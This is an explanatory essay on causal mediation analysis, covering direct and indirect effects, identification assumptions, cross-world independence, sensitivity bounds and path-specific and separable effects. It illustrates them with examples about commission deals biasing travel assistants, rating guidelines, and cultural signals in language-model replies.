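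The right-hand sides contain only averages and frequencies that an analyst could calculate from records of X, M and Y. The nested quantities drop out only because we assume that nothing confounds the three variables and that M(0) carries no information about Y(1, m). We assume nothing about the shape of the relationships, so the formulas allow for interactions.

Because the natural direct effect is a weighted average, a rare value of the mediator can contribute a lot to it. In the CPR study, about 93% of patients would not regain circulation before reaching hospital without a bystander's help. They contribute about 0.93 × 0.65 = 0.6 percentage points to the natural direct effect. The other 7% contribute slightly more, about 0.07 × 10.31 = 0.7 points.

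### Who gets the credit for the interaction?

The prompt's share of the deal's effect is 0.24 / 0.61 = 39% by the natural indirect effect and 0.48 / 0.61 = 79% by the total indirect effect. Both figures are correct, so a company could quote 79% if it wanted to blame its prompt, which is easy to edit, or 39% if it wanted to defend the prompt.

The 79% and 39% figures differ because the line and the fine-tuning interact. Alone, the line raises the rate of expensive recommendations by 0.30, and fine-tuning raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.70, which is 0.30 more than the sum. The deal brings the line to an extra 80% of companies, so the interaction adds 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 to the average. This increase requires both the line and the fine-tuning, and the 79% figure includes all of it in the prompt's share while the 39% figure includes none.

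The last table shows the same thing by comparing the two orders in which the changes can be made. Fine-tuning the model first and then changing the prompts gives steps of 0.13 and 0.48. Changing the prompts first gives steps of 0.24 and 0.37. In either order, the second step includes the extra 0.24, which appears only when both changes are in place. Pearl's 2001 paper states this as a theorem: the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change moves the prompts back while the deal is on, which has an effect of −0.48, so the total effect is 0.13 − (−0.48) = 0.61.

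Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes the share of an effect that is "owed" to mediation from the share that mediation explains by itself. In the paper's example, a training programme raises an exam's pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. About 30% of the gain is owed to the extra homework, meaning that it would disappear if the programme did not affect homework. The extra homework by itself, without the programme, would produce less than 8% of the gain. The
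second share is the relevant one for a school that hopes to save money by dropping the programme and just encouraging homework.

In some cases, neither route has any effect alone. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (2021) repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. A travel company could produce the same pattern by fine-tuning its model to favour the airline whenever the prompt contains some harmless-looking phrase. A report that gave only the two natural effects would then make the deal appear to have no influence.

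Reporting the interaction separately is therefore safer than adding it to either the direct or the indirect effect. The commission deal's effect of 0.61 then consists of 0.13 through fine-tuning, 0.24 through the prompt and 0.24 that arises only when the deal changes both. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (2024) divides the effect further, into four components. The 0.13 splits into 0.10 that fine-tuning would achieve without the line and 0.03 from its interaction with the line in companies that would have had the line even without the deal.

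### Which effect answers which question

If every company with a deal deleted the line, the rate at which their assistants recommend the more expensive flight would fall from 0.74 to 0.20, a drop of 0.54. This is larger than the total indirect effect of 0.48 because some of these companies would have had the line even without the deal, and deletion removes it from them too. If the companies without deals also deleted the line, their rate would fall from 0.13 to 0.10. The deal would then raise the rate by only 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20, which is the controlled direct effect with no line.

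Deleting the line everywhere would therefore remove 0.51 of the deal's 0.61, or 84%. Someone who predicted this from the prompt's 39% share of the effect would have badly underestimated it. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (2004) warns that if a natural indirect effect is half of the total effect, blocking the mediator would not necessarily prevent half of the outcomes due to the exposure.

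The controlled direct effects also show how much influence remains in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With no line in the prompt, the remaining influence is 0.10. But fine-tuning has also made the model more responsive to the line, and deleting the line doesn't undo that. If an employee later put the line back, the rate would rise to 0.80, compared with 0.40 for a model without the fine-tuning. An auditor who tested the assistant only after the deletion would find the controlled direct effect of 0.10 but miss the other one, 0.40, which can be found by also testing the model with the line.

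The natural and total indirect effects are better for identifying which route the deal used, because they depend on how companies would actually change their prompts. The total indirect effect measures how much of the deal's influence depended on those changes, and the natural indirect effect measures how much influence the changes would have had alone. The natural direct effect could also help predict the result of a rule. If a regulator stopped commission deals from affecting prompts but not fine-tuning, the deals would still have an effect of 0.13.

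Some epidemiologists doubt that natural effects can guide action. In *Mediation misgivings* (2014), Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose discuss hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer. Women on the therapy see doctors more often, so they have more mammograms, which find more cancers. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it has no way to give each woman on the therapy exactly the screening she would have had without the therapy. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend controlled direct effects, which correspond to something a health service could do.

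Pearl's 2001 paper gives an example that favors the natural direct effect. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for their other headaches, so the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect rather than the effect with everyone's aspirin fixed at one level. Naimi and colleagues reply to such arguments that any concrete way of switching off a route adds a new variable to the graph, and that the result is a controlled direct effect in the larger graph.

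This dispute matters less for AI systems, because the new variables already exist as files. A company can approximate Y(1, M(0)) by running the model it fine-tuned after the deal with the prompt it used before the deal. It can also approximate Y(0, M(1)) by running the old model with the new prompt. The old prompt is only a stand-in for M(0), since the company might have rewritten it this year even without a deal. Customers and most auditors don't have either file.

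### Multiplying regression coefficients

Much of the older research on mediation uses a simpler regression method that Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized in psychology in a 1986 article. One regression estimates a, the change in the mediator when the exposure goes from 0 to 1. A second regression includes both the exposure and the mediator, and estimates b, the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit change in the mediator when the exposure stays the same. The product ab estimates the indirect effect.

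This method works if there is no interaction. Suppose companies with both the deal and the line had a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.80. The line would then add 0.30 with or without the deal, so b = 0.30. The deal makes the line 80 percentage points more common, so a = 0.80 and ab = 0.24. The natural and total indirect effects would also be 0.24, the direct effect would be 0.10 by any definition, and the total effect would be 0.34. Pearl's 2011 paper shows that the method works even if the mediator's equation is nonlinear, as long as the outcome equation is linear.

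With the original numbers, the line adds 0.30 without the deal and 0.60 with it, so no single b is correct. A regression without an interaction term gives a value between the two. If half of the companies in the data have deals, b is 0.45 and the product is 0.36, which is 59% of the total effect. If 20% have deals, b is 0.36 and the prompt's share is 47%. If 80% have deals, the share is 71%. The share changes with the mix of companies, even though the assistants behave the same way in all three datasets.

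Researchers sometimes check the product by estimating the effect of the exposure with and without the mediator in the regression, and taking the difference. In the balanced dataset, the coefficient on the deal falls from 0.61 to 0.25, and the difference of 0.36 matches the product. This match is not evidence that the answer is right. Pearl pointed out in a 2011 paper that the two results are always equal in ordinary linear regression, even when there are confounders or the assumed direction of causation is wrong.

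Adding an interaction term solves the problem in this example by giving the analyst a separate b for each value of X. Multiplying a by the b without the deal gives the natural indirect effect, 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and multiplying a by the b with the deal gives the total indirect effect, 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

The product method can also fail when the regression needs no interaction term. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use logistic regression, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 by fitting a curve that flattens near both ends. The same coefficient therefore corresponds to a smaller change in probability near the ends than in the middle. Pearl considers a logistic model in which the coefficients for all three arrows are 0.5. The product is 0.25 and the direct coefficient is 0.5, so the share of the effect attributed to mediation is one third, however common the outcome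 is. But when the outcome's probability without the exposure is about 12%, the natural indirect effect is 28% of the total by Pearl's formulas, and the total indirect effect is 39%.

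## Confounding and the conditions for identification

The figures for the commission deal depended on the assumption that companies with and without a deal were otherwise alike. In practice, companies choose whether to sign a deal and what to put in a prompt, and their reasons may also affect what their assistants recommend. Statisticians call an effect identified if, under stated assumptions, enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Identifying natural effects usually requires four assumptions about confounding, one of which no ordinary experiment can check.

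### The four conditions

Let C be everything the analyst has measured about each company that the deal could not have affected, such as its size and age. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among companies with the same". The conditions are:

1. No further confounding of exposure and outcome: Y(x, m) ⊥ X | C
2. No further confounding of exposure and mediator: M(x) ⊥ X | C
3. No further confounding of mediator and outcome: Y(x, m) ⊥ M | X = x, C
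4. Cross-world independence: Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′) | C, where x and x′ are different values of the exposure

A company's location could confound the effect of the deal on the recommendation. Companies in the airline's home city are more likely to sign a deal, and their customers ask for the airline by name more often, so their assistants would recommend it more even without a deal.

A company with a large marketing department negotiates more deals and also writes more promotional prompts, so the department's size could confound the relationship between the deal and the prompt.

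Punctuality could confound the relationship between the prompt and the recommendation. Suppose the airline runs on time on some routes and late on others, and companies that mostly sell the punctual routes add the line to their prompts for that reason. A model trained on travellers' reviews would favour the airline on those routes even without the line.

Cross-world independence fails if the deal causes something that affects both the prompt and the recommendation. For example, the deal might give a company a live feed of the airline's fares, and staff might add the line to the prompt so that the assistant uses the feed. The feed might also lead to more recommendations by itself because it lists more of the airline's flights. A variable like this, called a recanting witness, generally blocks identification even if the analyst has measured it.

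The conditions do different jobs in the calculation of the nested quantity. Leaving out C to keep the notation short:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)

= Σₘ E(Y | X = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | X = 0)

The first line sorts companies by the prompt they would have had without a deal. The second line uses cross-world independence to ignore that sorting when averaging what their fine-tuned assistants would recommend. The 0.26 in the commission example relies on the same assumption. The third line uses the other three conditions to replace potential outcomes with averages and frequencies from the data. The data must also contain the relevant combinations of deal and prompt. If every company with a deal had the line in its prompt, nobody could observe how a fine-tuned model behaves without it.

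If a coin toss decided which companies got a deal, nothing about a company could affect whether it had one. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) explains that this secures the two conditions about confounding of the exposure, but not the other two. Companies would still write prompts for their own reasons. An experimenter could assign the prompts at random as well, which would remove confounding of the prompt and the recommendation. But the assigned prompts would no longer show how a deal changes what companies write, so the experimenter would need a second trial that randomised only the deal. Pearl (2001) shows that cross-world independence allows an analyst to combine the results of the two trials.

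### A guideline that asks for caution

An invented example shows what can go wrong when an experimenter randomises only the exposure. A developer adds a rating guideline that asks for caution on a random half of 1,000 topics. X is 1 for topics with the guideline, M is 1 if the raters approve cautious answers on a topic, and Y is 1 if the trained model answers cautiously. The wider culture is cautious about half of the topics in each group (U = 1), and this affects both the raters and the text on the web. The chance that raters approve cautious answers is

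P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4U.

The model learns its caution entirely from web text, so Y = U. The ratings have no effect on it, perhaps because of a bug. The guideline therefore has no effect on the model by any route.

Without the guideline, raters approve cautious answers on 10% of the 250 topics that the culture is relaxed about and 50% of the 250 it is cautious about, which is 25 and 125 topics. With the guideline, the numbers are 125 and 225. An analyst who knows nothing about U sees this:

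| | Raters approve cautious answers | Raters do not |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | model cautious on 125 of 150 topics (0.83) | model cautious on 125 of 350 (0.36) |
| Guideline | model cautious on 225 of 350 topics (0.64) | model cautious on 25 of 150 (0.17) |

The guideline raises the approval rate by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7. Among topics without the guideline, the model's rate of caution is 0.48 higher where raters approve of caution (0.83 versus 0.36, as rounded in the table). The mediation formula multiplies the two differences, which gives a natural indirect effect of 0.4 × 0.48 = +0.19.

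For the direct effect, the analyst compares the rows within each column. The model is 0.19 less cautious with the guideline in both columns, so the weighted average is

0.3 × (0.64 − 0.83) + 0.7 × (0.17 − 0.36) = −0.19.

Both true effects are zero. The analyst would get the total effect right, because the model is cautious on 250 of 500 topics both with and without the guideline. But the analyst would conclude that the guideline made the model more cautious through the ratings and less cautious in some other way, and might well think of a reason for the decrease.

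The false indirect effect arises because cultural caution makes both the raters and the model cautious. The false direct effect arises because the analyst compares topics with the same ratings. If raters approve of caution on a topic without a guideline asking for it, the culture is probably cautious about that topic. A guideline that asks for caution may itself be the reason raters approve, so the culture is cautious about fewer of the approved topics that have one. Statisticians call this collider bias.

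If the analyst had measured U and analysed the two kinds of topic separately, the model's behaviour within each kind would have been the same in every cell, and both effects would have been zero. Without U, the analysis wrongly attributes the influence of the people who wrote the web text to the raters and, through them, to the developer.

### A condition that experiments cannot test

Cross-world independence can fail even if the other three conditions hold and the exposure causes no confounder. Suppose one travel company in ten has a founder who loves the airline. Without a deal, only these companies have the line in their prompts. With a deal, 90% of companies have the line, whether or not their founder loves the airline, but those whose founders do fine-tune so heavily that their assistants always recommend the more expensive flight. The other companies' fine-tuned assistants recommend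 it with probability 0.11 without the line and 0.78 with it.

The averages for fine-tuned models are still 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.20 without the line and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.80 with it. But the average of Y(1, M(0)) is now 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.20, instead of the 0.26 that the formula gives. The natural direct effect of the deal is therefore 0.07, about half of the 0.13 in the previous section, although every observable number is unchanged.

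An experimenter could try to catch the error by assigning both deals and prompts at random. The four resulting groups would average 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.80, as in the original data, so there would be no sign of confounding. The founder affects M(0) and Y(1, m), but both can't be observed for the same company. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that, in general, data can't show how these two quantities depend on each other. Observing Y(1, M(0)) directly would require seeing the same company both without a deal and with one.

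*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) uses an example about river blindness to respond to the objection that such cases are unrealistic. Some people join a trial that assigns a drug at random and gives them access to a clinic that treats its side effects. Others can buy the drug themselves but cannot use the clinic. The exposure is being in the trial, the mediator is taking the drug, and the outcome is eyesight. People who readily accept treatment are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial. Inside it, the same people are more likely to use the clinic, which protects their sight. If the clinic's records are lost, no experiment on the three remaining variables would reveal the problem.

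Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, simulated a similar case with a hypothetical gene that slows people's walking if they don't have knee surgery and worsens their scars if they do. For a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the error in the direct effect was at most about 0.04 across settings they considered plausible. In the worst case, the formula gave −0.017 when the true effect was −0.055, so the estimate was less than a third of the true effect.

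An analyst can drop cross-world independence and report a range instead. For the commission deal, consider one yes-or-no recommendation per company. Without the line, 20% of the fine-tuned assistants would recommend the more expensive flight. The average of Y(1, M(0)) depends on how these assistants are spread between the 10% of companies that would have had the line without a deal and the other 90%. It is highest, at 0.30, if the assistants at the 10% would all recommend the flight only with the line, since the 20% then all belong to the other companies. It is lowest, at 0.10, if the assistants at the 10% would all recommend the flight only without the line. Subtracting 0.13, the average without a deal, puts the natural direct effect between −0.03 and 0.17. The data therefore rule out a large direct effect but do not show that there is any direct effect.

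Robins and colleagues allow one exception, a crossover trial in which the same subject goes through both conditions and the first has no lasting effect. This is rarely possible with patients but is possible with a frozen AI model. A tester can run the model under one condition, save some intermediate text, clear the conversation, and run the model under the other condition with the saved text inserted. If the tester also controls the randomness, this produces Y(1, M(0)) itself, so the tester doesn't need to assume cross-world independence. This method doesn't work when the mediator is a human decision, such as how a company writes its prompt or how a rater judges an answer, because nobody can reset the people involved.

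### Do cross-world quantities belong in science?

The same causal graph means different things in Pearl's model and in Robins's. In Pearl's model, each variable depends on its direct causes and its own random term, and all the random terms are independent. The prompt a company would write without a deal then depends on one random term, and what its fine-tuned assistant would do with a given prompt depends on another, so cross-world independence follows. In Robins's model, a graph implies only claims about what happens under one setting of the variables at a time, which experiments can in principle test. The case of the enthusiastic founders is compatible with the graph deal → prompt → recommendation (plus the direct arrow) in Robins's model but not in Pearl's. Robins and colleagues therefore point out that the statement "this is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until the speaker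 chooses a model.

The sceptics mainly argue that science should not rely on assumptions that no experiment could refute. Many of them also accept the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "No causation without manipulation", and no manipulation of the deal and the prompt produces Y(1, M(0)) for a company. Pearl's answer was "Causation without manipulation? You bet!", as quoted in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025).

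Pearl defends cross-world questions on practical grounds, because people need answers to them, as the manufacturer of the headache-causing drug did. Robins and colleagues reply that such examples usually describe a real change to the exposure, which they would rather study directly, as a separable effect.

Chen and Lin defend natural effects differently. They argue that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever, for every individual, either the exposure doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't change the outcome. The natural indirect effect always meets this criterion. The alternatives meet it only under extra assumptions that make them equal to the natural indirect effect, and experiments can't check those assumptions either. They conclude that researchers have to trade off how clearly a measure captures mediation against how well they can test its assumptions.

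The dispute continues. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe both the quantities and the assumptions as controversial, and look for cases in which ordinary information could replace the cross-world assumption. One example is a programme that chlorinates drinking water. Suppose that, without chlorination, tap water is contaminated exactly when the household has an upstream source of contamination, and that households without a source always have clean water. Whether a household has a source then reveals M(0), even if the household received chlorination. The nested quantity becomes an average of ordinary potential outcomes, calculated separately for households with and without a source. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such a marker exists in most settings.

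The sceptics are right that an estimate of a natural effect can depend on something the data don't contain. But researchers who drop natural effects also drop the question of whether a company's preference took effect through its own prompt. Andrews and Didelez recommend assessing cross-world independence separately from the other conditions and reporting bounds where possible. This seems better than ignoring the assumption or refusing to ask the question.

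### Drawing the mediator at random

The most common substitute is the randomised interventional effect. Instead of the prompt it would have had without a deal, each company gets a prompt drawn at random from those that companies with the same C would have had. G(0) is a random draw from the prompts that companies would have without a deal, and G(1) is a random draw from the prompts they would have with one. The interventional indirect effect is

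E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

This is the counterpart of the total indirect effect, and an analyst can estimate it without assuming cross-world independence. The analyst can also estimate it when the exposure causes a confounder, such as the fare feed, if that confounder has been measured. In the example with the enthusiastic founders, the usual formula gives 0.48 for the indirect effect and 0.13 for the direct effect. These are the correct interventional effects, but the natural effects are 0.54 and 0.07.

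An interventional effect predicts the result of shuffling prompts among companies. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anyone would do this in medicine, where it would mean assigning each patient's mediator at random. A firm that hosts many companies' assistants could shuffle their prompts quite easily, but the result may be little evidence of how the deal affected any particular company.

Miles shows that the interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even if nobody has a mediated effect. Suppose every company with a deal has the line in its prompt. Half would have the line even without a deal, and when they have a deal, their assistants recommend the expensive flight only if the line is there. The other half add the line because of the deal, but their assistants never recommend the flight, whatever the prompt contains. Without a deal, no assistant recommends it.

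The total indirect effect is zero because the deal doesn't change the first group's prompts and the second group's recommendations don't depend on their prompts. For the interventional effect, G(1) always contains the line, so half of the assistants recommend the flight. G(0) contains the line half of the time, so only half of the first group's assistants, a quarter of the total, recommend it. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. It comes entirely from taking the line away from companies that would have kept it without a deal.

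Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen wrote in 2017 that this could happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because the exposure would have to affect the mediator in one set of individuals and the mediator would have to affect the outcome in a completely different set. Miles replies that excluding such cases requires a further assumption. Even if the two sets overlap and every individual's mediated effect goes in the same direction, the interventional effect can have the opposite sign.

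Complete separation may be rare, but less extreme differences also matter. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, show that for a randomised exposure and a yes-or-no mediator, the total indirect effect minus the interventional one is

Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)).

The covariance is zero if the companies whose prompts change because of the deal are, on average, as responsive to the line as other companies. In the example above, the companies whose prompts change don't respond at all, and the covariance is −0.25. A nonzero covariance is a serious possibility for AI systems, because a company that expects its assistant to follow the line has more reason to add it when there is a deal. The covariance would then be positive, and the interventional effect would be too small.

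The covariance involves both M(0) and M(1), so researchers can't usually calculate it. Yu and colleagues offer a partial test. If the interventional direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect, at least one of them must differ from its natural counterpart. In data from an American housing voucher experiment, they estimated that the total effect of a voucher on a mental health score was 0.084, but the interventional effects added up to 0.002. They call the estimates illustrative because they lacked access to the restricted data. They also cite a review of 16 applied studies that used interventional effects, all of which blurred the difference between these and natural effects.

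### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Interventional effects do not help with ordinary confounding of the mediator and the outcome, which caused the errors in the caution example. An analyst who suspects a confounder but can't measure it can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the result. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) provides a method that needs only two numbers. The method expresses effects as ratios, so a direct effect of 2 means that the outcome's probability doubles.

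The first number, a, describes how the confounder differs between exposed and unexposed units with the same mediator value. It is the largest ratio between the frequencies of any one value of the confounder in the two groups. The second, b, is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the outcome at different values of the confounder, among exposed units with the same mediator value. If the exposure is independent of the confounder, as it is when an experimenter randomises it, and if measuring the confounder would make all four conditions hold, then the true direct effect is at least the observed one divided by

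B = ab / (a + b − 1).

B is never larger than a or b, so a and b must both be at least R to reduce an observed ratio R to 1, meaning no effect. The larger of the two must be at least R + √(R(R − 1)), the value both would need if they were equal.

Ding and VanderWeele apply this to a study of genetic variants that may cause lung cancer partly by making people smoke more. The estimated direct effect, the part not due to smoking, was a ratio of 1.72. A hidden confounder could explain this away only if both numbers were at least 1.72 and one was at least 2.83. The variants are only weakly associated with smoking, so Ding and VanderWeele suggest that a is probably no more than 1.4. B would then be less than 1.4, and no confounder could explain away the estimate, however strongly it affected cancer. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.34, and bringing that down to 1 would require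 a confounder that multiplied the risk of cancer by about 9.

In the caution example, the guideline seemed to make the model less cautious directly. The method is most useful for ratios above 1, so the analyst should swap the labels and treat the absence of the guideline as the exposure. The mediation formula then gives a numerator of 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.69 and a denominator of 0.50, so the ratio is 1.38. Confounding could explain this ratio away only if both numbers were at least 1.38 and one were at least 2.11.

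Caution in the wider culture is strong enough to explain the apparent direct effect. Among topics where raters don't approve of caution, the culture is cautious about 36% of topics without the guideline and 17% of topics with it, so a is 2.14. The model is cautious exactly when the culture is, so b is infinite. The analyst would not know these values, but could ask whether public attitudes to a topic might more than double the chance of a cautious answer. This is clearly possible because models learn from what the public writes, so the analyst should not report a direct effect.

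For the commission deal, the observed direct effect is 0.26 / 0.13 = 2, so to explain it away both numbers must be at least 2 and one must be at least 3.41. The enthusiastic founders exceed these thresholds. With a deal but no line, their assistants are nine times as likely as others to recommend the expensive flight. Companies with neither a deal nor the line have no such founders, so a is infinite. But the true ratio in that example is 0.20 / 0.13, or about 1.5, so the deal still has a direct effect. A confounder that passes the thresholds is strong enough to explain away a result, but may account for only part of it.

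## Following one route among several: path-specific effects

The travel company's commission deal had one mediator, the prompt, and a direct arrow that represented every other path. Real systems have more paths. Suppose a developer runs its own chat product and wants shorter answers. It can tell its raters to prefer short answers and also ask for short answers in the system prompt. If the answers then get shorter, someone may want to know how much of the change came through the ratings.

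The part of an effect that travels along a chosen set of arrows is called a path-specific effect. Pearl defined it in 2001 with a construction that works on any causal graph:

1. Mark the arrows on the chosen routes.
2. Change the exposure from its old value to its new one.
3. Let each variable respond to the change along marked arrows only. Along every other arrow, give it the input it would have had under the old exposure.
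4. Compare the outcome with what it would have been under the old exposure.

Let X be 1 if the developer wants short answers and 0 if it does not. R is the ratings, S is the system prompt, and Y is 1 if an answer is short. If X affects R and S separately, the effect through the ratings is

E[Y(R(1), S(0)) − Y(R(0), S(0))].

In the first term, the model trains on the ratings raters would give if the developer wanted short answers, but runs with the prompt the developer would write if the developer didn't want them. Natural effects are special cases of this definition. In a graph with one mediator, marking only the arrow from the exposure to the outcome gives the natural direct effect, and marking the two arrows through the mediator gives the natural indirect effect.

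If nothing confounds the variables and cross-world independence holds, an analyst can calculate the first term from ordinary data:

E[Y(R(1), S(0))] = Σ E(Y | R = r, S = s) × P(R = r | X = 1) × P(S = s | X = 0),

where the sum runs over all combinations of ratings and prompts. The frequencies of the ratings come from developers who want short answers, and the frequencies of the prompts come from developers who don't.

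In Pearl's own, harder example, the chosen route is X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. Holding Z or W constant would block the route, so both have to vary. The calculation uses the new value of Z for W and the old value for Y, so Z has two values at once. Pearl noted that this effect cannot be identified from data even without confounding, and left it to "inquisitive readers" to work out which path-specific effects can be.

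### One document for two teams

Four years later, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, solved the problem for effects estimated from controlled experiments. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, give a clear statement of the condition. In a graph without hidden confounders, a path-specific effect is identifiable unless some variable W meets all of these conditions:

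- a fully marked route leads from the exposure to W;
- a fully marked route leads from W to the outcome;
- another route from W to the outcome contains an unmarked arrow.

Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account in court and then withdraws it. Z is the recanting witness in Pearl's example, and the live fare feed in the previous section is another.

The developer's case has no recanting witness as long as the developer's preference reaches the raters and the system prompt separately. But suppose the developer writes one guideline document, D. The raters take their standards from it, and the product team uses it to write the system prompt. The graph is now X → D, with the branches D → R → Y and D → S → Y, so D meets all three conditions for a recanting witness.

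Suppose a developer's document includes a request for short answers only because the developer wants them. Isolating the route through the ratings would require the raters to work from a document with the request and the product team to work from one without it. This can't happen, because there is only one document.

An invented example shows what this does to an estimate. Suppose 40% of developers' documents would ask for short answers even if the developer had no preference, and 60% would ask for them if it did. Raters and product teams follow the documents exactly. Experimenters have also set the ratings and the prompts independently, and found these shares of short answers:

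| | Prompt does not ask for short answers | Prompt asks for short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings do not favour short answers | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ratings favour short answers | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The preference raises the overall share from 0.42 (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.10) to 0.58 (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10), a total effect of 0.16. The effect through the ratings depends on which documents the preference changes.

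Perhaps it adds the request to 20% of documents and never removes it. For the developers whose documents gain the request, combining new ratings with old prompts would raise the share from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. Nothing would change for the other developers, so the effect through the ratings is 0.2 × 0.20 = +0.04.

The same frequencies could also arise if the preference changed every document, adding the request where it would have been absent and removing it where it would have been present. Combining new ratings with old prompts would then raise the share by 0.20 for 60% of developers and lower it by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30, for the other 40%. The effect through the ratings would be (0.60 × 0.20) − (0.40 × 0.60) = −0.12.

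No experiment on these variables can distinguish the two cases, so the analyst doesn't even know the sign of the effect. The second pattern is odd, and an analyst who can rule out removals can report +0.04. The assumption that there are no removals is easy to accept for a single yes-or-no request, but much less safe for a real guideline document, where a new preference may lead the writers to add some passages, cut others and reword the rest. A similar problem arises with Anthropic's constitution, which also reaches the model by two routes.

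### Splitting the exposure

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, who object to cross-world assumptions, instead ask whether the exposure has components that somebody could set separately. Their example is smoking, which might cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the rest of the smoke affects the heart but not blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the effect of the other components, and would involve only potential outcomes that can really occur.

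The effect of one component, with the other held at a stated value, is a separable effect. For the guideline document, let D_R be the version that the raters get and D_S the version that the product team gets. The separable effect of the raters' version is

E[Y(D_R = 1, D_S = 0) − Y(D_R = 0, D_S = 0)].

In the example this is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the product team's version contains the request, the effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both numbers are larger than +0.04 because they measure the influence of a request in the document, while +0.04 measured the influence of the developer's preference, which changes only some documents. Multiplying 0.20 by the 20-point rise in requests recovers the +0.04, but only if the preference never removes a request. Splitting the document therefore measures the effect of the request but doesn't solve the original problem. Robins and colleagues prove that their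 approach and the older one are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

Splitting an exposure is often easier in software than in medicine. The argument has several steps:

1. Preferences usually reach an AI system as text, such as guidelines, prompts and messages. A tester can copy a text and edit one copy without affecting the other. A drug has no separate copy for each organ, so a doctor can't give aspirin to a patient's blood and keep it from the stomach.
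2. Someone decides who reads each copy. A manager can send different documents to two teams. If an assistant has one module that searches for flights and another that writes the answer, an engineer can put the operator's instruction to favour an airline in only one module's prompt.
3. The tester can run every combination on the same frozen model, including those that never occur in normal use, which is rarely possible with a patient.

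Pearl's 2001 paper illustrates this idea with a firm that opens or closes causal routes by choosing whom to tell about a decision. The firm can conceal the decision from a competitor, which shows what the decision is worth without the competitor's reaction. It can also bluff by letting the competitor believe in a decision that the firm has secretly told its own agents to ignore.

Splitting a prompt takes almost no work, but splitting a rating guideline requires collecting new ratings and retraining the model. Chemists can sometimes make a drug without one of its components, but they then have to show that the remaining components still act as they did in the original.

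Splitting the document may also fail to separate the routes in practice. Suppose the product team tries out the newly trained model before writing the prompt, finds that its answers are already short, and leaves out the request for short answers. The raters' version of the document has then changed the prompt. The experiment still measures the effect of giving the raters that version, but that effect no longer runs through the ratings alone. The same happens if the two teams compare documents. A tester can check for this by changing only the raters' version and seeing whether the prompt changes.

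Separate parts of a message can also carry overlapping information. If a tester deletes "I am from Korea" from a message written in Korean, the language is still a strong clue to the user's country. The tester can set the statement and the language independently, but can't conclude from deleting the statement alone that the model has no information about the country.

### Culture by label and by language

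Two studies from 2026 split cultural signals in this way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and questioning a doctor, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of nine countries, the models received the dilemmas in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. A baseline for the United States used English and named no country. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with these averages:

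| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Local language | 3.94 | 3.74 |

This has the same form as the table of prompts and models for the commission deal. Stating the country in an English message lowers the score by 0.52, and switching to the local language then raises it by 0.03. Switching the language first lowers the score by 0.29, and stating the country then lowers it by another 0.20. Each difference is a separable effect of the label or the language, with the other either absent or present. On average, the language matters mainly when the message doesn't name the country. A natural explanation is that the models use the language as evidence of where the user comes from.

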